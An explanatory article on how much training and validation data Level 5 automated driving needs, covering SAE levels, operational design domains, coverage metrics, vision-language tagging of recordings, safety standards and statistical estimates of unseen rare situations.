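# Data coverage for Level 5 automated driving: how much training and validation data is enough

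## What Level 5 and data-driven development mean

Level 5 is the highest level on the scale that engineers and regulators use to describe how much of the driving a vehicle does itself. A Level 5 vehicle would drive on any road and in any weather that an ordinary human driver could manage, with nobody on board responsible for the driving. Developers increasingly train driving software on recordings of real traffic instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Whether they can reach Level 5 therefore depends in good part on how much data they need, what kind they need, and how they can tell when they have enough.

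Having enough data to train a model is different from having enough evidence that the finished vehicle is safe, though people often confuse the two. A team can have plenty of training data and still have very little evidence about safety.

### The six levels

The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, its document number. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014 and published the current edition in April 2021. Work on revising the parallel version, which SAE publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN.

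The level of automation depends on whether a person or the system does two jobs. The first, the "dynamic driving task", is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what is there. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. The second, the "fallback", is taking over or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle.

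| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who handles the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human, with help on steering or on speed | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System steers and controls speed; human supervises | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | Human, on request | Limited conditions |
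| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | Unlimited |

The limited conditions in the last column are called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE's committee defined the ODD in the 2018 edition, as quoted by the standards body ASAM, as the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a system. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A system has exactly one ODD, however many conditions it includes, and they must all hold at once. If the ODD is a mapped city centre in daylight without snow, driving there at noon in snow is outside it.

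The driverless services now on the road are Level 4. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the SAE scale in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts Waymo's robotaxis at that level and reports that no system was at Level 5 at the start of 2026. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026) still classified Waymo as Level 4 in August.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that J3016 imposes no performance requirements. A system designed for Level 5 would not drop to Level 4 just because it met a road it could not drive. Because SAE has no test for Level 5, "enough data for Level 5" cannot mean enough to pass one. The level alone also does not indicate how often the vehicle crashes.

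### Level 5 comes without a list of conditions

SAE defines Level 5 as "sustained and unconditional" performance of the whole driving task and the fallback, without any expectation that a user will need to intervene. According to a note in the definition, "unconditional" means that the system can drive anywhere on the road network in its region of the world, in any road conditions in which a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary vehicle. Its design doesn't restrict it by weather, time of day or location.

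Level 5 does not require a vehicle to drive in every condition or country. It may pull over and wait in conditions that the typical driver could not handle either, such as a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that can handle all mapped roads in the United States that a human driver could navigate, and the definition does not require that vehicle to drive in Tokyo as well. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, treat country borders as the logical boundary between environments. They neither expect nor want one model to behave identically everywhere, because traffic laws and pedestrian habits differ.

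Even with those allowances, a Level 5 developer can't restrict the ODD to conditions its data cover, which is the most useful tool a Level 4 developer has. A Level 4 team that lacks data on snow can leave snow out of the ODD. The vehicle then has to recognise snow and stop somewhere safe, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes for a Level 4 vehicle that meets a snowstorm or darkness outside its domain. The team can leave out a whole city in the same way. SAE points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles, which have very narrow ODDs, have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 5 team needs data that cover the full range of conditions a typical driver can handle.

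Nobody has written those abilities down, so a team that wants a checklist for Level 5 must write its own. If the list omits something that ordinary drivers manage, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, the vehicle still has to deal with it. SAE also gives no way to determine whether a typical driver could manage a particular sleet storm, yet the vehicle has to decide during the storm whether to continue. Its developers therefore need recordings of both bad weather that people drive through and worse weather in which they stop.

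### Behaviour learned from recordings

The older way to build a driving system is to write rules. For example, an engineer decides that the vehicle should wait if an oncoming car is less than a set number of seconds away, and codes that rule. If the rule turns out to be wrong, someone finds the line and changes it. Ullrich and colleagues find that such hand-crafted systems are traceable but generalise poorly, because each new environment requires more manual work.

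In data-driven development, engineers build a model with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and a training procedure sets them using recorded driving. According to MarkLines' *Software Series 9* (2023), a summary for the car industry, the advantage is that recordings let a system respond to events the engineers may not have anticipated. The same summary notes that teams use only a small portion of the enormous amount they record.

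The dataset thereby takes over part of the role of a specification. In a rule-based system, a document or a piece of code states what the vehicle should do at a wet junction at night. In a learned system, much of the wanted behaviour exists only as examples. If the examples are missing, so is that part of the specification, and no reader of the code will notice the gap. Repair changes as well. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that classical bug fixing is impossible for a learned system that misses an obstacle, because nobody knows what its individual parameters mean. The developers can add data and retrain, and then they have to check what else has changed. (They still write some requirements by hand, traffic law being the obvious case, so the dataset is only part of the specification.)

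A system's architecture affects what data a team needs. A modular system typically separates perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (where it will go next) and planning (what path to take), and each module can have its own training data and measure of error. An end-to-end model goes from sensor readings to a driving path in one piece. Ullrich and colleagues judge that end-to-end models can perform and generalise better, but are harder to explain and need extensive retraining to adapt. If a modular vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming car, engineers can check whether perception missed the car or planning misjudged the gap, whereas with a pure end-to-end model they mostly see only the bad path. Much current research is on hybrids that keep recognisable modules but train them together.

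A common way to train a model to drive is imitation learning, in which the model learns to do what a human driver did. For each recorded moment *i* there is a sensor reading *xᵢ* and the path *yᵢ* that the driver took. The model, a function *f* with parameters *θ*, outputs a path *f(xᵢ; θ)*, and training adjusts *θ* to make the total distance between the model's paths and the driver's as small as possible. Nobody has to write rules for individual situations. The method's weakness is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

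### Why training miles make poor validation miles

Training data are the recordings used to set the model's parameters. Validation data are evidence that a team keeps separate from training and uses to judge whether the finished system is safe enough. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation split" to mean data they check while tuning a model, but good results on that data are weak evidence of safety because they used it during development.

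If a team uses the same miles for training and validation, good results may show only that the model has memorized them. This mistake is easy to make with driving data because recordings are continuous and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the team splits frames at random between the two sets, near-copies end up in both. Splitting by whole drives is safer, and splitting by place and date is safer still.

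Validation miles also stop being useful for validation once engineers train on them. Suppose a vehicle fails at a particular junction during validation. The engineers add the recording to the training set and retrain, and the new model handles the junction. That is a sensible use of the recording, but the model's success there no longer counts as independent evidence, and the recording cannot be returned to the validation set.

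The two purposes also have conflicting requirements for the mixture of data. Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a toy system that tells dogs from cats and recognises 95% of cats but only 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both counted correctly, but in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, a customer would experience 90.7% accuracy. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results to match the German ratio.

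For driving, a good training set usually differs from a good validation set. A team that wants its model to learn a rare and difficult manoeuvre will add many extra examples of it to the training set, so a failure rate measured on that set would badly misstate the rate in service. A set with the proportions of real traffic would give the right rate, but might contain too few examples of the manoeuvre for the model to learn much.

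Wiesbrock proposes testing independently of development, on cases in proportion to how often they occur in the ODD. This approach is sound, and it looks feasible for a train on known track, the report's worked example. Level 5 would require knowing the proportions for all driving in a region, which are much harder to determine.

### Four meanings of "enough"

An unprotected left turn in rain at night illustrates the difference between Level 4 and Level 5. In a country that drives on the right, the vehicle has to cross oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back, and headlights glare off the wet road. A Level 4 operator could suspend service in the rain or plan routes that avoid the turn. A Level 5 vehicle could sometimes make three right turns instead, but it will eventually have a trip that requires the left turn.

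A developer who claims to have enough data on this turn might mean that **the listed conditions are covered**. The team's list includes this turn, and the dataset contains some agreed number of recordings of it. If the team counts each condition separately, thousands of left turns, rainy hours and night drives would satisfy the list, but the dataset might still have no recording that combines all three.

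The developer might mean instead that **new data rarely brings anything new**. The latest thousand wet night-time turns look much like the ones already on file, so collecting more adds little. This measure has the advantage of not relying on anyone's list, but it does depend on where the vehicles go. A fleet that keeps passing through the same forty junctions will stop finding anything new fairly soon, but that result applies only to those junctions.

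The claim can also mean that **more data no longer improves the model**. For example, the team trains on 10,000 such turns, then on 20,000, and the error on turns kept out of training hardly changes. This is a good reason to stop collecting more of the same data, but it doesn't show that the vehicle turns safely, because the error can level off while it is still too high. If the cameras cannot pick out an unlit cyclist through the spray, more recordings from those cameras will not help much.

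The last meaning is that **the evidence bounds the crash rate**. The team counts how often the finished vehicle has made the turn and how often it has crashed, then calculates how high the true crash rate could still be. Suppose a vehicle crashes on average once in every 400 of these turns, an appalling rate, and each turn carries the same independent risk. It would still have about an 8% chance of completing 1,000 turns without a crash. A clean record of 1,000 turns is therefore weak evidence of safety, even though 1,000 recordings of the same turn might cover every item on the checklist several times.

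A low crash rate across all miles can hide poor performance in rare situations. Unprotected left turns on rainy nights, for example, are such a small share of most driving that a fleet could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. A Level 4 operator who suspects this can exclude those turns until the evidence improves, but a Level 5 system must be able to make them, so its developer has to find the evidence.

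## How a dataset is measured against the operational design domain

A team that wants to claim its dataset covers driving conditions must define those conditions in a form it can count. It usually starts from a published taxonomy, turns that into attributes with fixed sets of values, labels its recordings with those values, and counts them to find values with too few recordings. People make judgements at every step, and the final coverage percentage depends heavily on those judgements.

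### From a taxonomy to a list of gaps

A taxonomy of driving conditions is a tree, with broad headings at the top and more specific ones below. The taxonomy in ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as lanes, road edges, junctions, signs and temporary roadworks, and it also includes traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) is an earlier taxonomy with the same three branches. Many researchers use a six-layer model from the German PEGASUS project, which puts roadworks and digital information in layers of their own.

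These taxonomies describe the surroundings but not what the vehicle has to do in them. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) proposes a list of 21 behaviours to add: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for freight yards. Combining a behaviour with a set of conditions gives a testable scenario, such as a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. Shinde and colleagues, who work at the self-driving truck company Torc, call the list illustrative. But a dataset does need some label for behaviour, because a recording of a car queuing on a rainy night should not count towards left turns on rainy nights.

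The team then gives each attribute its values. Some values are obvious (a junction either is a roundabout or isn't), but for continuous attributes such as rainfall, speed and lane width, somebody has to choose the cut-off points. ISO wants boundaries to be objective, so "heavy rain" should be defined as a number of millimetres per hour that two people would apply in the same way.

The next step is to tag each recording with these values. The vehicle's position and a map give the type of road, and the vehicle's path gives the manoeuvre. A weather service can supply a rough estimate of the rain. All these sources contain errors. A map may be out of date, and a weather service that reconstructs past conditions from a model can show no rain for an hour in which the street had a shower.

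In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) counted road features and searched for gaps for a truck dataset they planned to record around Darmstadt, Germany. They took the GPS tracks of two public datasets and looked up the roads along them in OpenStreetMap, a map edited by its users. nuScenes, recorded from cars in Boston and Singapore, passes only four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, from Bavaria, passes ten. A similar query for everything within 10 km of central Darmstadt returned 66 roundabout segments open to trucks, which they merged into 33 roundabouts because the map often splits one roundabout into several segments. They also found 49 tram crossings, and some junctions where both roads are about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the legal maximum width of a truck in Europe.

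That comparison produced a practical list of places to drive, but it counts only places. Three hundred passes through the same roundabout would count as one, and OpenStreetMap doesn't record whether a cyclist was ever on it. The search for narrow junctions also worked only where somebody had entered the widths of both roads.

Kroth and colleagues rate gaps in road network coverage as the easiest to plan for, since a driver can go to a roundabout. A team can plan for rain only in part, by watching the forecast. Temporary roadworks and the behaviour of other road users are so hard to plan for that crews have to record them when they come across them.

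The other option is to generate the missing scenes. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) presents this approach as a way for Nuro, an American developer of self-driving technology, to validate its ODD. Its example is a synthetic scene generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. This is the company's own account, so it is much better evidence of what Nuro does than of how well the method works. A team that fills gaps this way would benefit from counting recorded and generated scenes separately, since a generated scene may differ from a real one in ways that affect the model.

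### Tagging with vision-language models

Maps and weather services don't record worn lane markings or a sign hidden behind a branch. People can label these by hand, but this is slow. Vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions and answer in text, are a cheaper alternative. To label a new condition, an engineer can add it to the instructions without training a new detector.

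In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could name 232 concepts in images. They took the concepts partly from ISO's taxonomy and partly from their own development work, and found ten images of each. They left out moving objects such as pedestrians, which existing detectors already handle well. Each image had one correct label, for the main thing it showed, so the test measured recall, the share of images for which the model named that concept.

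The instructions given to GPT-4o greatly affected its recall. With all 232 labels in one flat list, recall was 0.40. Splitting the list among five prompts, each for an "expert" in signs, markings, scenery, weather or conditions that hinder perception, raised it to 0.59. Adding step-by-step reasoning instructions to those prompts raised it to 0.73, but increased the instructions from about 1,400 to roughly 24,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per image. When the model first had to identify the type of street and then choose among labels that suited it, recall fell to 0.22 because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

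With the best instructions, the four models that Ünal and colleagues compared had these recalls:

| Type of concept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Conditions that hinder perception | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
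| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the images were mostly daytime scenes picked to show each concept clearly, and footage from an ordinary wet night would probably be harder. Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving but good enough for offline work in which people check the results.

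Tagging errors distort the count of a dataset, even though the counting is done offline. If a model recognises each of three conditions 73% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will tag all three correctly in only 39% of the recordings that contain them. The team would then see gaps that don't exist and send vehicles out to fill them.

False tags are worse, because they hide real gaps. In a second test, on a public collection of street images with coarser categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of what it reported was wrong. False tags distort the count most for rare conditions. Suppose a condition appears in 1,000 of a million clips, and a model finds 730 of them but also wrongly tags 1% of the other clips. Of the 10,720 clips with that tag, only about 7% are genuine. If the team's target was 5,000 clips, it will think it has more than twice what it needs.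 People therefore need to check the clips tagged with rare conditions before counting them. They should also check a random sample of the untagged clips to estimate how many the model missed.

### Too many combinations to collect

Even with perfect tags, a team has to decide which combinations of conditions it wants. Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. A one-minute clip of each would add up to more than 18 years of recordings. Collecting them in real traffic would take far longer because common combinations keep recurring. Some combinations, such as heavy snow at 30°C, are impossible, and the team has to identify and exclude these so that they don't count as gaps.

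As a compromise, software testers use *t*-way coverage, which checks whether every combination of values of every *t* attributes appears in the data, for some small number *t*. With *k* attributes of *v* values each, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ such combinations, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes out of *k*. For *t* = 2, known as pairwise coverage, ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125.

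| Attributes taken together (*t*) | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 45 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 120 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 210 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1 |

Pairwise coverage is far more attainable because each recording supplies 45 pairs at once. It works well in software when a fault needs only two settings to coincide. It can also leave out exactly the situation that a developer is worried about. Take three attributes with two values each, and a dataset with four recordings:

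| Recording | Manoeuvre | Weather | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left turn | Rain | Day |
| B | Left turn | Dry | Night |
| C | Straight on | Rain | Night |
| D | Straight on | Dry | Day |

The four recordings contain every possible pair of conditions, including left turn with rain, left turn with night, and rain with night, so pairwise coverage is 100%. But none of them shows a left turn on a rainy night, and three-way coverage is only 50%. Raising *t* to 3 would expose this gap, but a failure that also depends on an unlit cyclist involves four attributes, and adding a worn windscreen wiper makes it five. Nobody can say in advance how many conditions must coincide for a learned model to fail.

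The score also depends on how finely the team divides its attributes. Suppose all the rain in a dataset is light. If the attribute has two values, rain and no rain, the dataset covers both and scores 100%. If it has five values (none, light, moderate, heavy and torrential), the same recordings cover two of them and score 40%. Splitting every bin into the same number of smaller bins can lower the score but can't raise it.

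A team can raise its coverage score without recording new data by splitting bins it has already filled. If it has filled eight of ten bins, it scores 80%. If it then divides one well-filled bin into five that are all still full, it has filled 12 of 14 and scores 86%. The coverage scores of two companies are therefore comparable only if both use the same bins.

### Two questions and four metrics

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, separate two questions that teams can easily run together. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and their subject is the collection of scenarios that a team extracts from recorded driving. They ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, and also whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings themselves. A team can fail on the second question while doing well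 on the first, if its software for extracting scenarios skips things that the sensors recorded.

One way to measure how well a dataset covers the operational design domain is to count its scenarios by category and tag. Scenarios belong to categories, such as another car cutting in, and each can carry tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number wanted for each combination of tag and category.

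Tag coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) ÷ (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. Because of the minimum, a surplus in one pairing can't make up for a shortage in another. Suppose a team uses two tags and two categories, wants ten scenarios for each of the four pairings, and has 50, 10, 4 and 0. These count as 10, 10, 4 and 0, which makes 24 out of 40, or 60%.

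The other three metrics check the scenarios against the recordings. Time coverage looks at each time step *t* and counts the scenarios in progress, *M*(*t*):

Time coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *M*(*t*)) ÷ (*n* × number of time steps)

With *n* = 1 this is simply the share of the recording during which at least one scenario is happening. Actor coverage takes the set *A* of relevant road users, for example everyone who comes within 20 metres of the vehicle, and the set *B* of those who take part in some scenario:

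Actor coverage = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A*|

A road user could pass close by without belonging to any scenario, then join one when it is already far away, and actor coverage would still count it. The last metric closes that loophole by checking each moment at which the road user is relevant. *Tₐ* is the set of those moments for road user *a*, and *K*(*a*, *t*) is the number of scenarios that include *a* at time *t*:

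Actor-over-time coverage = (1 ÷ |*A*|) × Σₐ [(1 ÷ |*Tₐ*|) × Σₜ min(1, *K*(*a*, *t*))]

De Gelder and colleagues tried all four on HighD, a dataset of car and truck movements that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. It holds more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one whose coverage they were measuring, which gave 109,986 small datasets, and assumed that it could see everything within 100 metres. Their software then looked for ten categories of scenario and found over 200,000 examples. The commonest, with 102,308, was following a car that was cruising in the same lane. The rarest was merging into an occupied lane, with 819. (These scenarios are not all separate events. When one car overtakes another, the same few seconds count as overtaking for the first car and as being overtaken for the second.)

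With 18 tags and ten categories there were 180 pairings to fill, and tag coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. In the published counts, the scarcest pairing has 12 scenarios, so coverage stays at 100% up to *n* = 12 and then starts to drop. At *n* = 100 it still works out at 96.6%, but eight of the nine pairings that fall short involve the vehicle itself changing lanes, which is one of the more demanding things a car does on a motorway.

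Time coverage was about 75%. For the rest of the time, the vehicle had no other vehicles around it, or none whose behaviour fitted any of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding an eleventh category, for a vehicle with no vehicle ahead of it, would raise the figure to 100%. A single category called "driving on a motorway" would also give 100% but record nothing useful, so a perfect score on this metric is easy to get and may mean very little.

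Actor coverage reached 100% only for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres. It was already lower at 15 metres, because in a traffic jam the second car ahead can be that close without belonging to any scenario. Including vehicles in neighbouring lanes lowered the score substantially, and including vehicles behind lowered it further. The actor-over-time results were similar but generally a little lower.

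Errors in extraction and tagging both distort these scores. False detections of cut-ins, for example, raise coverage of the recordings. Improving one kind of coverage can also reduce the other, because a team that adds rare categories to account for more of its recordings will find it harder to fill every tag in each category. Some pairings of category and tag will always be nearly empty, since few cars cut in on a single-lane road. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify what score would be good enough.

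### Full coverage of a motorway says little about a city

HighD contains cars and trucks on motorways. The 18 tags describe the type, position, relative speed and movement of those vehicles, so the dataset could include examples of every tag. None of the tags concerns pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights, weather or darkness.

Adding one tag for a pedestrian near the road lowers HighD's tag coverage at *n* = 10 from 100% to 95% (18 of 19 tags), because no scenario in the dataset has that tag. Now suppose 17 more city tags and ten city categories, such as an unprotected left turn, are added, and HighD has nothing for any of them. The same recordings that scored 100% would then fill 180 of 720 pairings and score 25%.

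The high score was correct for what de Gelder and colleagues set out to measure. It would be misleading only if quoted for a vehicle with a wider ODD. Shared tags make that mistake easier because "vehicle changing lane left" also applies in cities, where a driver may be changing lanes to get around a stopped bus with passengers stepping out from behind it.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

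Tag coverage gives every pairing the same weight, whether drivers meet it daily or once in ten years. If three conditions make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of driving and a dataset contains only the two common ones, it covers 67% of the list but 99.9% of the driving. The 99.9% figure is more useful for predicting average performance, but it barely reflects the missing condition, which is dangerous if that condition is a child running into the road.

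Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial methods such as pairwise testing cannot support statistical claims about a learned system, because they don't account for how often each case occurs. He therefore adds probabilities to the taxonomy. A Bayesian network is the obvious way to do this. It gives each attribute a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. These tables grow very quickly. An attribute that depends on four others, with five values each, needs a table of 625 rows, and adding a sixth value to one of those four adds 125 more.

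In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how common each value of an attribute is overall and write formulas for how one attribute affects another. Algorithms then compute a full set of joint probabilities that fits. The formulas are needed because overall frequencies don't determine how often values occur together. If it rains in 10% of driving hours and is dark in 40% of them, anywhere from 0% to 10% of hours could be both rainy and dark. Assuming that rain and darkness are unrelated gives 4%, but in many places they are related.

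With such a model, a team can draw test cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many it needs for a given accuracy target. It can also check whether its training data are badly balanced, or reweight the results of tests it has already run. But his worked example is still the train. On roads, a team most needs the frequencies of rare combinations, and it has the least data on those, so the model's output for them will mostly reflect the formulas the engineers chose.

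Frequency is also a poor guide to what a team should test next, since common conditions are usually well tested already. *What to Test Next* (Aich, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring rule for combinations of ODD conditions that a team has not tested. A combination ranks higher if it lies in a rare, under-tested region, and also if the model has failed in similar conditions. For example, failures with cyclists on wet roads at night would raise the rank of cyclists on wet roads at dusk. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, provided that similar conditions cause similar failures.

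### Deriving the domain from the data

All of these methods begin with a list that experts wrote. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go the other way and derive the ODD from recordings. Every recorded condition becomes a point in a space whose dimensions are measurements such as temperature or visibility. Around each point *i* they place a bell-shaped function *αᵢ*(*x*), which is 1 at the point itself and fades towards 0 with distance. They then combine these functions into one value for any new condition *x*:

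*α*(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*))

Two recordings that each give *x* a value of 0.5 together give it 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition belongs to the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold, which the authors set using held-out data. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, they shrink the nearby functions until those examples fall below the threshold.

A simpler approach is to draw a boundary around all the points, but that can enclose conditions nobody recorded. A dataset with dry days at 30°C and heavy snow at −10°C would seem to include moderate snow at 10°C. Christensen and colleagues use functions that avoid this by following the data closely. They tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its value for road traffic, which has many attributes that aren't measurements, is still unproven.

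Deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from a dataset would suit a Level 4 developer who wants to declare only the conditions for which there are data. It is circular as a test of coverage, because an ODD derived from a dataset will always fit that dataset. If no vehicle in the fleet has ever driven in fog, fog will be outside the derived ODD and will not show up as a gap.

### What standards and guidance ask of a dataset

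A count of conditions is only part of what a safety assessor will want to see. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, gives a list of properties that Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, summarise: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. AMLAS, guidance that researchers at the University of York wrote for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, sorts its data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The two overlap a good deal. For left turns on rainy nights, in a country that drives on the right, a dataset could fall short in these ways:

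| Property | An example of falling short |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The recordings come from a country that drives on the left, where a left turn doesn't cross oncoming traffic |
| Completeness | Every junction in the recordings has street lighting |
| Balance | Only 20 of 10,000 turns involve a cyclist |
| Accuracy | Labellers marked wet roads as dry, or missed cyclists in the spray |
| Independence | The training and test sets contain the same junctions |

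According to Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, completeness in ISO/PAS 8800 means that all required data and labels are present and that they cover the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. An assessor can check this against a document. Whether the data contain everything that occurs in real traffic is a broader question, and the answer depends on how good the document is.

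Independence means that no information leaks from one dataset into another. Abbaspour and colleagues consider it violated when neighbouring video frames are split between training and test sets, or when all the data come from the same streets in the same weather. They also report that when researchers divided nuScenes and another public dataset, Argoverse 2, so that no location appeared on both sides of the split, models that build road maps from sensor data performed significantly worse. The earlier scores had therefore depended partly on places the models had already seen.

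ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. Verifying a dataset means checking it against its written requirements, and validating it means checking that it serves its purpose in realistic use. If the requirements omit unlit junctions, a dataset without any can pass verification, and the team would find the problem only during validation or after release.

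### For Level 5 the list is a hypothesis

A coverage percentage needs a total to divide by. ISO says that its taxonomy applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, and describes the ODD of a Level 5 system as "unlimited", which gives a developer no total. The developer can still use the taxonomy to list every type of road, weather and road user they can think of. But that list is a hypothesis about what ordinary drivers encounter, and it could contain errors that measuring a dataset against it would not reveal.

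ISO recognises a version of this problem at the lower levels of automation. It distinguishes the ODD, which the system's designers specify, from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will work. It says that, in all practical cases, the ODD definition will not cover everything in the target domain. ISO's approach is to define the boundary objectively and build in a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. A Level 5 vehicle mostly cannot rely on this approach, because it may give up only where a typical driver would.

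The developer can at least test the hypothesis against recordings. De Gelder's metrics for time and actors help identify moments and road users that no category on the list covers. However, they can still miss important behavior by a road user who fits a category. Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light, and the list has a category for pedestrians near the lane. The officer counts as a pedestrian, so actor coverage is 100%, but the tags don't include the gesture, which the vehicle has to obey. Somebody has to watch the clip, notice what is missing, add it to the list and have the old recordings tagged again.

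Discovering an item that the dataset doesn't adequately cover lowers the coverage score. If a team has covered all 400 items on its list and then finds 20 more in a year of driving, each with too few recordings, its coverage drops from 100% to about 95%, even though it now has more data and a better list. For Level 5, the rate at which new items turn up is therefore more informative than the percentage, and statisticians can use that rate to estimate how much is still unseen.

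## Rare situations and how much remains unseen

Suppose engineers log the type of every notable event that a test fleet encounters, such as "cyclist overtaking on the right" or "ladder in the lane". The log gains new types every day in the first weeks, but a year later it may gain only one a week. The team wants to know the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet in the log. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and they can estimate it without knowing what the missing types are.

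The missing mass probably falls slowly in driving because there is a long tail of many kinds of situations that are each rare but together make up a regular part of what a fleet encounters. How slowly it falls depends on how steeply the probabilities drop from common types to rare ones.

### How quickly the missing mass falls

Give each type *i* a probability *pᵢ*, so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that one observation is not of type *i* is 1 − *pᵢ*. If observations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. A type that the log lacks adds *pᵢ* to the missing mass, and a type that the log contains adds nothing. Summing over all types gives the expected missing mass:

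*M*(*n*) = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

Common types add almost nothing to this sum because the log almost certainly contains them. One extremely rare type also adds little, but many of them together can add a lot. The types that individually add the most have a probability of about 1/*n*, which means the fleet would have encountered each of them about once on average.

In the easy case, all *K* types are equally likely. Each has probability 1/*K*, and the missing mass after *n* observations is (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ, or approximately *e*^(−*n*/*K*), so it decays exponentially. With 1,000 types, about 2,300 more observations cut the missing mass to a tenth, whether it starts at 10% or 0.1%.

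Now suppose that the probabilities follow a power law, *pᵢ* = *C* × *i*^(−*a*), where *i* is the type's rank from commonest to rarest, *a* is greater than 1, and *C* makes the total equal 1. With *a* = 2, the tenth type is a hundred times rarer than the first. After *n* observations the log contains most types with a probability above 1/*n* and lacks most of those below it. The boundary lies at the rank *r* where *C* × *r*^(−*a*) = 1/*n*, which gives *r* = (*Cn*)^(1/*a*). The types beyond that rank have a total probability of about

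∫ *C* × *x*^(−*a*) d*x* (from *r* to infinity) = *C* × *r*^(1−*a*) ÷ (*a* − 1)

With this value of *r*, the missing mass falls roughly as *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)). Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 10^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times as much data. That factor is 100 for *a* = 2, 1,000 for *a* = 1.5 and a million for *a* = 1.2.

| Observations | Missing mass, 1,000 equally likely types | Missing mass, power law with *a* = 2 | Missing mass, power law with *a* = 1.5 |
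|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.22% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.069% | 0.94% |

After 1,000 observations, the power-law distributions look more favorable than the others because a few common types of situation account for most of what happens. Progress slows later, so a team that extrapolates from its first months will be much too optimistic.

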